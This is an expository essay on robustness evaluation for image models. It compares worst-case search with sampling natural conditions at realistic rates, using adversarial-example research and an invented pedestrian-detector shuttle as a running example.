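# Should natural image perturbations be tested as if an adversary chose them?

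## The question and the measures it turns on

An image model is a program that takes a picture and outputs a label, such as the kind of object in the picture or the position of a pedestrian. Its accuracy often drops when the picture changes in ways that leave the content alone, such as when the camera tilts a few degrees, fog comes in, or a low sun shines into the lens. A natural perturbation is a change of this kind that arises without intent. In *A.I. Robustness*, a survey of 380 papers, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) separate research on natural perturbations from research on adversarial ones, which somebody computes to make a model err. They describe natural perturbations as more likely to occur in the real world.

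Evaluators can test a model against natural perturbations in two ways. They can search the allowed conditions for the one on which the model does worst, or they can sample conditions at random, at roughly the rates they occur in the world, and count the errors. The search method comes from computer security, where attackers look for the worst case. No one chooses natural conditions such as fog to make a model fail, but researchers disagree about whether evaluators should test as though someone did. The disagreement matters in practice because the two methods can give the same model very different scores.

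### From a photograph to a set of conditions

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label and $f$ is the model, so $f(x)$ is the model's answer. A transformation $T$ uses a few numbers, the perturbation parameters $\theta$, to turn the image into a changed image $T(x;\theta)$.

Rotation is the easiest case to write down. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, turned each picture about its centre by an angle $\alpha$ and then shifted it by $\delta u$ pixels sideways and $\delta v$ pixels vertically. The pixel at position $(u,v)$ moves to

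$$\begin{bmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} \cos\alpha & -\sin\alpha \\ \sin\alpha & \cos\alpha \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} u \\ v \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} \delta u \\ \delta v \end{bmatrix}.$$

Here $\theta = (\alpha, \delta u, \delta v)$, so three numbers determine what happens to all of the roughly 89,000 pixels in a 299 × 299 image.

Weather has no formula that short, so some researchers implement $T$ by rendering the scene again in a driving simulator with more fog or a lower sun. Others train a second network to imitate the change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes how to learn a "model of natural variation" from data when nobody can write one by hand.

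The test also depends on the choice of a perturbation set and a distribution. The set $\Theta$ contains every parameter value that the test allows. Engstrom and colleagues, for example, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image. The distribution $P$ gives the probability of each value when the evaluator samples from $\Theta$.

### Three measures

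Average accuracy is the share of correct answers when the evaluator draws conditions at random from $P$:

$$A_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \Pr_{\theta \sim P}\big[f(T(x;\theta)) = y\big].$$

$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}$ is the average over the test images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) proposed a measure of this form, with a distribution meant to approximate how often each corruption occurs in reality.

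Failure probability looks at the same draws from the side of the errors. For a single image it is

$$p_{\text{fail}}(x) = \Pr_{\theta \sim P}\big[f(T(x;\theta)) \neq y\big],$$

and its average over the test images equals $1 - A_{\text{avg}}$. Papers on "probabilistic robustness" report the complement, the chance that the answer survives a random perturbation, and they differ on a detail that can change the score. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, compares the answer on the perturbed image with the model's own answer on the original. A model that mistakes a pedestrian for a post in clear weather, and goes on doing so in fog, then counts as robust on that image. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compare with the true label, as the formulas above do. For a safety test the true label is the better reference.

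Worst-case accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation:

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \min_{\theta \in \Theta}\; \mathbf{1}\big[f(T(x;\theta)) = y\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so one failure anywhere in $\Theta$ gives an image a score of 0. The formula does not include $P$, so a condition that occurs once in a century counts as much as one that occurs every morning, provided both lie in $\Theta$. In practice, evaluators estimate the minimum by searching, and a search that misses failures overstates worst-case accuracy.

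Suppose a model is tested on one photograph of a pedestrian under 100 equally likely sun angles and fails at 2 of them. The same 100 answers give an average accuracy of 98%, a failure probability of 2% and a worst-case score of zero on that image.

The name "worst-case accuracy" can mislead, because the score is worst-case over $\theta$ but still an average over test images. If the toy case had 1,000 photographs, of which 900 never cause an error and 100 each fail at 2 of the 100 angles, worst-case accuracy would be 90% and average accuracy would be 99.8%. The 90% is the share of images on which the search found no error, and it depends on which images the evaluator collected. It does not describe the worst thing that can happen to the shuttle, car or scanner that uses the model.

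The order of averaging and taking the minimum also matters. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the minimum on the outside in their adversarial measure, which applies one perturbation to all the images and reports the accuracy for the most damaging choice. Suppose the 100 fragile photographs fail at angles spread evenly over the range. Any single angle then causes only 2 of the 1,000 to fail, so this score is 99.8%, the same as the average. If all 100 fail at the same two angles, it falls to 90%. The usual score takes the minimum separately for each image because an attacker can tailor a change to each one. But a low sun shines on every pedestrian along a street at once, so for weather and light the outside minimum is the accuracy under the worst single condition, a physical meaning that the usual score lacks.

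### How worst-case evaluation began

The practice is older than modern neural networks. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace it to work on spam filters in 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen edits to an email could get it past a simple classifier while people could still read the message. Security researchers describe such attacks with a threat model, which specifies who might attack the system, what they want, what they know and what they can change. In the most severe version, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its trained parameters. Biggio and Roli tie worst-case evaluation to this assumption, with the worst case representing the strongest opponent a designer might face.

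In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image's pixels that would make a network output a chosen wrong label. They found one for every sample they tried, and it was usually too small for a person to notice. In one set of photographs, the network labelled every image "ostrich" after they added a different faint pattern to each. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

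Their comparison with random noise explains why searching became the standard method. On one small network that read handwritten digits, crafted changes with an average size of 0.058 (on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1) caused errors on 100% of the images. Random noise of size 0.1 caused none. Even at size 1, where the digits were hardly readable, random noise left 51% of them correctly classified. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image will rarely hit. They said they did not know how often such inputs appear and left that question to later research. An evaluator worried about attackers doesn't need to know the frequency, because an attacker will search for these inputs deliberately, but it is much of what an evaluator of natural perturbations wants to know.

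Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, defined the new inputs by their "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations", which puts intent into the definition itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then gave the idea the form that most later work uses. For each image they allow a set $S$ of pixel changes $\delta$, and they score the model by

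$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(x+\delta,\, y)\Big],$$

where the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. (In their paper $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, not the conditions.) The attraction of the formula is the guarantee that comes with it: if the loss is small even at the maximum, no change in $S$ can fool the model on that image. Mądry and colleagues note that statisticians had used expressions of this type since Abraham Wald, long before anyone applied them to image attacks. So the mathematics does not need an attacker. The set $S$ does, because in their account it formalizes what the adversary has the power to do.

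### From pixels to rotation and weather

The same formula covers natural perturbations if $T(x;\theta)$ replaces $x+\delta$ and $\Theta$ replaces $S$. Engstrom and colleagues made this substitution for rotations and shifts. Objects in real photographs are often off-centre or tilted, whereas crafted pixel patterns, they argued, are contrived and unlikely to exist outside the laboratory. Because small rotations and shifts lowered accuracy even when chosen at random, and much further when chosen by search, they concluded that adversarial robustness should be a concern outside security as well.

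Later papers studied weather. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (Machiraju and Balasubramanian, 2020) called fog and similar conditions "natural adversaries" and used a generative network to add them to road images to test models that steer a car. *Distracting Downpour* (2023) was closer to the original attacks. It tested models that estimate motion between video frames, comparing randomly placed snow, rain and fog with versions that an optimizer had adjusted to increase the error. It used 3,000 rain streaks or 60 fog clouds per scene.

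These two kinds of weather test share a vocabulary but differ in how likely the conditions they find are to occur. Visibility is one number, and each of its values describes a state of the air that could occur. An arrangement of 3,000 streaks takes thousands of numbers to describe, and although each streak is realistic, the chance that rain would fall in exactly the arrangement the optimizer found is negligible. Searching over thousands of parameters is therefore close to the pixel attack again, unlike searching over a few physical ones, which finds a condition that a forecaster could name.

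Average-case testing developed over the same period. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 types of corruption, including snow, frost, fog and changes of brightness, to a standard set of photographs at five levels of severity each. It scales a model's errors for the difficulty of each corruption, then averages them. The benchmark's formula weights corruptions by how often they occur, but the published score weights all 15 types equally, which treats frost on the lens as being as common as a change in daylight.

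Zhao nonetheless finds that most robustness research concerns worst-case questions. Zhang and colleagues, who scored 229 trained models on both kinds of robustness, go further and write that every earlier robustness benchmark dealt only with the worst case, but ImageNet-C, which is six years older than their benchmark, is an exception.

### The operational design domain and a shuttle

For a vehicle, the natural source of $\Theta$ is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a driving system is designed to operate. BSI's vocabulary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) uses the definition from SAE J3016, a standard of the automotive engineers' society SAE, and adds that the conditions can include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only within a defined area, in daylight, and at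 no more than 25 miles per hour (about 40 km/h). An ODD like this determines which conditions belong in the test ($\Theta$), but not how common they are ($P$).

The example that runs through the following sections is invented. A town operates a low-speed shuttle on a fixed route, and a camera on the shuttle feeds a pedestrian detector. For simplicity, the detector is right on an image if it finds the pedestrian and wrong if it does not. Three parameters vary:

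- sun elevation, from 0 to 60 degrees above the horizon
- visibility, from 50 to 2,000 metres
- camera roll, the sideways tilt of the camera, within 5 degrees of level

A single $\theta$ combines the three, for instance a sun at 4 degrees, visibility of 120 metres and a roll of 1 degree. $\Theta$ is the whole box of such combinations. To estimate $P$, the town would need its weather records, the shuttle's timetable and some idea of how far the camera mount slips between inspections.

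Experiments suggest that the first two parameters matter. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran five object detectors, mostly on simulated road scenes, and found that poor light, such as that caused by fog or a low sun, reduced their performance most. The target was a stop sign, not a pedestrian, so the result doesn't predict how large the effect would be for the shuttle.

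The same study contains a formula for stopping distance that makes the lower limit on visibility easier to judge. With speed $s$ in km/h, reaction time $r$ in seconds and road friction $f_r$, the distance in metres is

$$\frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250\,f_r}.$$

At 40 km/h, with a reaction time of one second and a friction coefficient of 0.25 for wet asphalt, the stopping distance is about 37 metres. The shuttle can therefore stop within the 50 metres visible in the thickest allowed fog, but only if the detector finds the pedestrian almost as soon as the pedestrian comes into view. If the detector misses the pedestrian for even a second and a half, the shuttle can't stop in time.

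Suppose the detector works in nearly all weather sampled from the town but fails at a few combinations of low sun and thick fog. Critics of worst-case testing, including Zhao, argue that when nobody is attacking the system, the evaluator should estimate how often it fails and check that the risk is acceptably low, because requiring that it never fail is often unnecessary. Defenders reply that random perturbations are not enough to evaluate robustness, because models fail at particular configurations that an evaluator has to search for. *Eva-VLA* (2025) makes this argument about models that control robots.

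## The objection that no attacker chooses the weather

Before deciding between search and sampling, an evaluator can ask who or what sets the perturbation parameters. For the shuttle, the date, time and route determine the angle of the sun, the weather determines the visibility, and vibration slowly loosens the camera mount, which changes the roll. None of these processes responds to the detector's weaknesses. A vandal who twists the camera also changes the roll, but may have picked the angle because the detector fails there. Critics of worst-case testing hold that the right test depends on whether a person chose the angle, even though the resulting images could be identical.

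### An adversarial example needs an adversary

Much of the reasoning behind this view comes from a dispute within security research. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticized researchers who claimed to make image models more secure by protecting them against tiny pixel changes. Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker supplied in order to cause an error. An unaltered photograph counts if someone submits it because it fools the model, but noise that arose by accident does not, however badly the model handles it.

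Under this definition, anyone who claims a gain in security has to state a threat model, including whether the attacker needs to cause a particular error or just any error, and whether the defender can adapt once attacks begin. Gilmer and colleagues sort the inputs the attacker can produce into five classes.

| Class | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Receives a random input and may change it only in ways that no person could detect | None found |
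| Content-preserving perturbation | Receives a random input and may change it visibly, as long as the content survives | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Produces any input that looks genuine to a person | Walking past face-recognition cameras and guards in disguise |
| Content-constrained input | Produces any input that carries a required payload | Spam and malware |
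| Unconstrained input | Produces any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and found none. Yet well over fifty papers used rules close to this, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change its pixels only slightly. Real attackers are less careful to hide their changes. For example, people who pirate a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will tolerate it.

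The papers under criticism usually gave the example of a stop sign that somebody alters subtly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Wind also blows signs over, some junctions lack the sign they should have, and pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs on them. The car's designers therefore have to cope with missing and misread signs whether or not anyone attacks. The camera records the same scene whether the wind or a vandal knocked the sign down, and in both cases the car needs a control system that stays safe when the camera finds no sign. The cause still matters because it affects how often the scene will occur, and where.

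In their even simpler "test set attack", the attacker changes nothing and submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Against a model with a 5% error rate, this takes 20 attempts on average. If a defence against pixel changes raises the error rate to 8%, it takes 12 or 13. Gilmer and colleagues list eleven papers whose defences raised the error rate on ordinary test images, and so made this attack easier. They also found people on Twitter who had fooled a phone app for recognizing hot dogs with objects like a granola bar and a traffic cone.

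Given these examples, they recommend measuring error on families of transformations that the developers held out of training, rather than searching for the worst tiny change. The transformations must be held out because a network trained on one kind of random distortion can become good at that kind alone. They tested the model for handwritten digits that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. No one had yet broken the model within that limit, but its accuracy fell to 0% when they altered only the background and left the digit legible. They could also cause an error by drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which took a median of six attempts.

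Gilmer and colleagues recommend testing a model on kinds of image change that were left out of its training. They concede that this is a limited test against an intelligent opponent, because random changes affect a model less than crafted ones do. The shuttle has no such opponent, so the recommendation suits it better than the systems they wrote about. The town could train the detector with simulated fog and low sun, then test it in rain.

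### Extending the critique to weather

Gilmer and colleagues criticize only work that claims a security benefit. They exempt studies with other motives, such as better generalization, and the wider literature that treats learning as a game against an opponent. They also call for more work on natural changes, citing a finding that object detectors can miss one object when another moves around in the background. They do not argue against worst-case tests of weather, and using their critique against such tests would require a further argument.

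That argument can start from their remark about who moves first. If an attacker's method of producing inputs does not depend on the defender's model, the method amounts to a fixed probability distribution, and the defender can collect samples from it. Weather fits this description, since fog forms equally often whichever detector the town buys. It therefore has a distribution $P$, and the failure probability under $P$ describes how often the detector will fail in the conditions the shuttle meets. Since no opponent picks those conditions, the evaluator should sample from $P$ rather than take the minimum over $\Theta$.

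The independence premise holds for the weather, but less firmly for the conditions in which the shuttle runs. If the detector does well in its tests, the town may extend the service into the evening, which would raise the share of images with a low sun. $P$ would then depend on the model, even though no one intends an error. The town can deal with this by measuring again whenever the timetable changes.

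A harder problem is that $P$ can exist without anyone knowing it. Three years of records might contain only four mornings with both thick fog and a low sun. An estimate of average accuracy could then be right for the year as a whole but give the town almost no information about those mornings. The case for searching among rare conditions depends largely on how serious a failure would be, because that determines whether such mornings deserve more weight than their frequency gives them.

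Some of the complaints about pixel tests also do not apply to weather tests. Gilmer and colleagues objected that pixel tests assumed restrictions no real attacker would accept, and so corresponded to no situation a deployed system would face. Thick fog with a low sun, however, does occur. They also objected that researchers could not measure the worst case reliably, because finding the worst pixel change is NP-hard (no efficient general method is known) and stronger attacks had overturned the reported results of 18 defences. The shuttle test has only three parameters. In steps of one degree of sun elevation, 50 metres of visibility and one degree of roll, there are 26,840 combinations, and an evaluator with a fast simulator could try them all. The complaint about lost accuracy does apply. If training for fog made the detector worse on clear days, the town would need a reason to accept that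 loss.

Defenders of worst-case testing can also argue that it was never only about attackers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, lists measuring worst-case robustness as a purpose separate from defending against an adversary. It says that a study of a spam detector whose opponent cannot inspect the model needs a very different evaluation from a study of the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision system. So there can be a reason to search for the worst case even without an attacker, but an evaluator still has to explain why the worst case is worth knowing for a given system.

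Engstrom and colleagues found errors with a few random rotations and shifts, which is good evidence that evaluators should test rotations but does little to show that they should search for the worst ones. If one random draw in ten causes an error, ten draws will turn up at least one error about 65% of the time, and ordinary sampling will measure the problem well. Search has a clear advantage only where failures are so rare that random draws miss them. Even there, errors on crafted images may not be independent of errors on random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) present evidence in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that the two have a common source.

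### Goodfellow's dissent and the break-even rate

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 critique, disagreed with his colleagues in a subsection of the same paper. They had written that a model which errs on a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that the volume is irrelevant in most cases. His example is the fast gradient sign method, an attack that computes a single altered image from each original. These altered images occupy no volume in the space of possible images, yet most undefended models get them wrong, and an attacker can generate them directly. He argued that it matters for security whether errors are easy to find, whether they repeat, and whether different models share them.

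Goodfellow also doubted that the usual test set resembles the conditions a deployed model will face. He thought it was usually too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is, so developers should estimate how often attackers will appear and choose a model accordingly.

The estimate leads to a simple break-even formula. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that come from attackers. Let $A_u$ and $A_d$ be the ordinary accuracy of the undefended and the defended model, and let $R_u$ and $R_d$ be their accuracy under attack. The defended model is at least as accurate overall when

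$$(1-p)A_d + pR_d \;\ge\; (1-p)A_u + pR_u .$$

Write $a = A_u - A_d$ for the ordinary accuracy that the defence costs, and $b = R_d - R_u$ for the accuracy that it gains under attack. The condition becomes $pb \ge (1-p)a$, or

$$p \;\ge\; \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The paper's worked example comes from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018), which trained a network to give similar outputs for an image and an attacked version of it. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the defended network classified 27.9% of images correctly, against 0.7% for a regularly trained network, so $b$ is 27.2 percentage points. Gilmer and colleagues report that the defended model was preferable only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Under the formula, that threshold implies that $a$, the accuracy lost on ordinary images, is about 2.1 points. The defended model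 scored 72% on those images, so the undefended one must have scored about 74%.

The example also shows how much the threshold depends on the quality of the search. Kannan and colleagues ran their attacks for at most ten steps. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran theirs for up to 1,000 on the models that the developers had released, and accuracy under attack fell to 0.6%. The gain $b$ can then be no more than 0.6 points. If the defence still lost 2.1 points of accuracy when there was no attacker, attackers would have to be present at least 78% of the time before it improved accuracy overall. The developers accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released, so the 27.9% may have held up better under a longer attack.

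For weather, $p$ in the formula is the share of running time in which a harsh condition occurs. Suppose that retraining the town's detector lowers its accuracy by half a point in ordinary weather and raises it by 20 points in thick fog with a low sun. Retraining breaks even when $p$ is 0.5/20.5, or about 2.4%. If those conditions occur only 0.3% of the time, the retrained detector makes more errors over the year than the old one.

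Against an attacker, $R_u$ and $R_d$ are worst-case accuracies. On a foggy morning no one picks the most damaging change for each image, so the town should measure the 20-point gain by sampling conditions within the fog. The break-even rate then compares average accuracies under $P$. Goodfellow's dissent therefore supports adversarial testing where attackers exist, but it doesn't justify ignoring how often natural conditions occur. The break-even rate does count every error equally, though a missed pedestrian is worse than an unnecessary stop.

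### Older versions of the distinction

The idea that chance and malice call for different precautions is much older than image models. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, described two devils a person might face. The Manichaean devil is an opponent who wants to win, bluffs, and changes tactics as soon as we begin to understand them. The Augustinian devil is only the disorder of the world and the measure of our own weakness. It may be hard to understand, but once we understand it, it does not change to confuse us again.

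Wiener rejected the proposal that a scientist should play safe and act as if nature were malicious. He argued that precautions against tricks nobody is playing waste research effort, and he called this "shadow-boxing with ghosts". He allowed an exception for living things, since a germ can mutate after medicine seems to have beaten it. Fog and sunlight do not adapt to a pedestrian detector, so on this point his argument applies to the shuttle with little adjustment.

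Another part of his argument fits less well. Wiener wrote that a chess player's worst moments decide the result, because an alert opponent exploits every mistake, whereas a physicist's best moments decide the outcome of research. The physicist's bad days matter less because a failed experiment can be repeated, but a shuttle that fails to detect a pedestrian cannot repeat the encounter. Its worst moments may matter a great deal even though nobody is waiting to exploit them, so the absence of an attacker does not by itself justify measuring only average performance.

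Computer security also distinguishes malicious errors from random ones. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham wrote about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which machines identify each other. An opponent who controls the network can alter these messages at will, so the designer in effect has to program a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They contrasted this with the more common task of programming Murphy's computer. Schneier explains in the foreword to *Security Engineering* that this is a computer that suffers from random errors and mistakes.

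One of their cases shows why random testing is a poor way to find the flaws in Satan's computer. A British bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, and its cash machines checked the PIN against the strip when the main computers were offline. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine replaced the account number on his own card with someone else's and withdrew the victim's money using his own PIN. Random damage to a strip would hardly ever produce another customer's valid account number, so years of trouble-free operation would have given the bank no evidence about this flaw.

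Anderson and Needham hoped, however, that the lessons of Satan's computer would help with Murphy's, and suggested that designers of fault-tolerant systems might find it useful to imagine a thoroughly wicked machine. An evaluator can use this advice to find weaknesses without treating the resulting score as a forecast of the detector's performance. If a search finds that the detector fails at a sun elevation of 4 degrees, the town has a fault to repair, even if no attacker chose that condition.

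The distinction also affects where money should go. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) modelled how to divide a limited budget among sites at risk. The best policy concentrates the money on the sites where it has the most effect if the threat is chance, but spreads it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if the threat is an opponent.

Suppose that in every 100,000 images the shuttle takes, 5,000 have a low sun and the detector fails on 4% of them, while 100 have thick fog and it fails on 30%. The town can afford to halve only one of these failure rates. Halving the rate in low sun prevents 100 failures and halving the rate in fog prevents 15, so if the weather is the only threat, the town should work on low sun. If an opponent could choose the condition, that work would achieve nothing, because the opponent would choose fog. Even without an opponent,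 the town should work on fog first if a failure there did ten times as much harm as one in low sun.

### Conditions that deployment makes likely

A philosophical version of the objection concerns what it takes to know that a model's answer is right. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that users should trust a model only if they can know its outputs are correct, and that a high rate of correct answers is not enough to give them that knowledge. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock may happen to be right but does not know the time, because the belief could easily have been false. Philosophers call a belief safe if it is also true in similar situations where the person would hold it.

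"Similar" here refers to states of the world, whose similarity need not match any distance between images. Vandenburgh illustrates this with chest X-rays. If the patient had stood a few centimetres to one side, almost every pixel might differ, yet the situation would be nearly the same. For a hacker to have replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, a great deal about the world would have to be different, even though the two images would be identical. On this account, a trustworthy model should handle small natural changes such as a shift of position, but it normally need not handle an elaborate forgery.

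Vandenburgh concludes that knowledge requires a model to withstand the shifts and attacks that are likely where people use it, not every possible attack. Human judgement would fail the stricter standard too, since someone could paint a mule to look like a zebra, yet visitors to an ordinary zoo still know that they are looking at zebras. Vandenburgh makes an exception for settings where nobody can secure the inputs and the attackers are probably sophisticated, such as face recognition on social media.

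This supports the critics of worst-case testing, but it does not support using a single average over the year. Vandenburgh describes a model that detects Covid-19 reliably but mistakes SARS for it. Its diagnoses can be safe in a hospital with almost no SARS patients. In a hospital with many, every Covid diagnosis it makes is unsafe, even when correct, because the patient could easily have had SARS. Similarly, the shuttle's detector fails at certain combinations of fog and low sun, which are very unlikely on a clear afternoon but could easily occur on a foggy November morning. On such a morning, the operator cannot rely on its report of an empty road, even though its accuracy over the year is excellent.

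An evaluator who takes this seriously would report failure probabilities separately for each circumstance in which people will rely on the model. Vandenburgh says only that an error counts as a near possibility when its probability is above some threshold. The town would have to set that threshold on other grounds, such as the harm an error would do.

### Attackers who exploit natural conditions

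Either nature or an attacker can set the parameters of some perturbations. Shadows are the best-studied case. They fall on road signs naturally, and *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (2022) notes that they had worried engineers working on sign recognition for some time before Zhong and colleagues presented them as an attack in *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022). The attack compares shadows of different shapes and positions and selects the one that most misleads the classifier. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) extends the attack to signs in Street View photographs, where the shadow has to be worked out separately for each image because the camera angle varies.

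A shadow of this kind looks natural, so a passer-by would have little reason to suspect anything. It is a non-suspicious or content-preserving attack in the terms of Gilmer and colleagues. They complain that researchers' tests assume a kind of subtlety that the attackers don't need, but that complaint doesn't apply here. The evaluator should search over shadows if someone might plausibly cast one on purpose. Otherwise, the evaluator should sample the same shadows at random, weighted by how often trees and buildings cast them.

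An attacker can also leave the scene alone and choose the view. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) discusses a hypothetical "adversarial photographer", who may photograph an object from any viewpoint but does not edit the pixels afterwards. It says that researchers had not yet studied this attack thoroughly by experiment. An innocent visitor could have taken any of the same photographs, but the attacker selects the views that fool the model, while the visitor does not know which ones do.

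In cases like these the evaluator can divide the parameters into those that an attacker controls, $\theta_a$, and those that nature sets, $\theta_n$. If the attacker acts after seeing the weather, the appropriate score searches over the first group and averages over the second:

$$A_{\text{mixed}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta_n \sim P}\Big[\min_{\theta_a \in \Theta_a} \mathbf{1}\big[f(T(x;\theta_a,\theta_n)) = y\big]\Big].$$

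This score is average accuracy if the attacker controls none of the parameters and worst-case accuracy if the attacker controls all of them. For the shuttle, $\theta_a$ might be the camera roll, if vandals can reach the mount, and $\theta_n$ the sun and the fog. An attacker who has to commit in advance, for instance by putting up a fixed object that casts a shadow at every hour, is weaker because the same choice has to work in all weather. The minimum then moves outside the average over $\theta_n$, so the score rises or stays the same.

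An attacker who chooses the time and place can influence which conditions the detector faces, even though nobody can create the weather. Suppose the shuttle runs for 4,000 hours a year and the detector is unreliable during 12 of them, or 0.3%. Someone who wanted to stage a collision for the insurance money could read the forecast and wait for one of those hours. Random sampling would give them a weight of 0.3%, although nearly all such attempts would happen then. Even so, this attacker can use only conditions that occur on the route and last long enough to exploit. The evaluator should therefore search the weather that the town gets, and can leave out combinations of extremes that $\Theta$ includes only because it is a box.

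## The case for worst-case testing of rare conditions

Even without an attacker, the town has to consider how much harm a rare failure could do. Fog makes the shuttle's failures more harmful because it leaves less time to recover from them. If the camera can make out a pedestrian 200 metres away, the detector has nearly 15 seconds to find the person before the shuttle must brake, so a miss in one image hardly matters. In the thickest allowed fog, the detector has about 1.2 seconds.

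The break-even rate for retraining can take account of this. Let $k$ be the harm from an error in the harsh condition divided by the harm from an ordinary error. If retraining costs $a$ in ordinary accuracy and gains $b$ in a harsh condition that takes up a share $p$ of the running time, it reduces total harm when

$$p \;\ge\; \frac{a}{a+kb}.$$

In the earlier example, losing half a point to gain 20 points in thick fog with a low sun was a bad trade because those conditions made up only 0.3% of the running time. It becomes a good trade if an error in those conditions does more than about 8.3 times as much harm as an ordinary error.

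This is still average-case reasoning, because the town has to know $p$. Defenders of worst-case testing argue that random tests can miss the failures that matter, that rare failures happen regularly in a large fleet, that the odds may be unknown, and that one condition can cause many failures at once.

### Failures that random sampling misses

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* compares a system that fails one time in a billion with a system that never fails. If each random trial fails with probability $p_{\text{fail}}$, the chance that $n$ independent trials expose at least one failure is

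$$1-(1-p_{\text{fail}})^n .$$

For a million trials of the first system, this is $1-(1-10^{-9})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0009995$, or just under 0.1%. An evaluator who ran a million trials on each system would almost certainly see no difference between them. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes about three billion trials. At 1,000 simulated images a second, that would take 35 days, and the evaluator would have to repeat it for every new version of the detector.

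Someone trying to make the system fail may find the difference much sooner. The guide argues that if a powerful opponent tries to make the system fail and cannot, that is strong evidence that no unforeseen randomness will make it fail either.

But a search can miss the failure too. The guide says evaluators can usually only approximate the worst case, because an exact answer may require trying every allowed perturbation. Estimating average accuracy, by comparison, often takes only a few hundred or a few thousand samples. When a search finds no errors, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was. The guide therefore tells evaluators to design attacks for the particular system they are testing, since standard attacks with standard settings may fail for reasons unrelated to robustness.

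How much a search adds also depends on why the failure is rare. Suppose the detector fails whenever the sun is below 3 degrees and visibility is below 100 metres, and only one image in a million comes from such weather. If the evaluator draws 5,000 images according to how often each kind of weather occurs in the town, the chance of seeing the failure is 0.5%. These conditions fill about 1/780 of the box $\Theta$, so if the evaluator spreads the 5,000 draws evenly over the box instead, the chance rises above 99%. To find this failure, the evaluator has to ignore how common each kind of weather is, but does not need a search guided by the model's errors.

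A guided search is more useful when failures fill a tiny part of the box. A failure region spanning a tenth of a degree of sun elevation, a tenth of a degree of roll and 5 metres of visibility takes up about one part in 23 million. Five thousand uniform random draws would almost certainly miss it, and so would the grid of 26,840 combinations. A guided search could find it if the detector's confidence drops gradually around the region, because the search can move towards lower confidence. If confidence stays high right up to the region's edge, the search does little better than random sampling.

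Even if the search finds a failure, the town still won't know how often to expect it. A failure at a sun elevation of 4 degrees and a visibility of 120 metres might happen every week in November or once in a century, and the town can only find out which from weather records.

### Rare failures in large fleets

If the detector fails with probability $p_{\text{fail}}$ in each of $N$ encounters with pedestrians, the expected number of failures is $N p_{\text{fail}}$. At a failure probability of one in a million, the town, with one shuttle and 60,000 encounters a year, would expect one failure in about 17 years. A manufacturer that sold the same detector for 2,000 such shuttles would expect about 120 failures every year, so it can't accept a failure probability that the town might.

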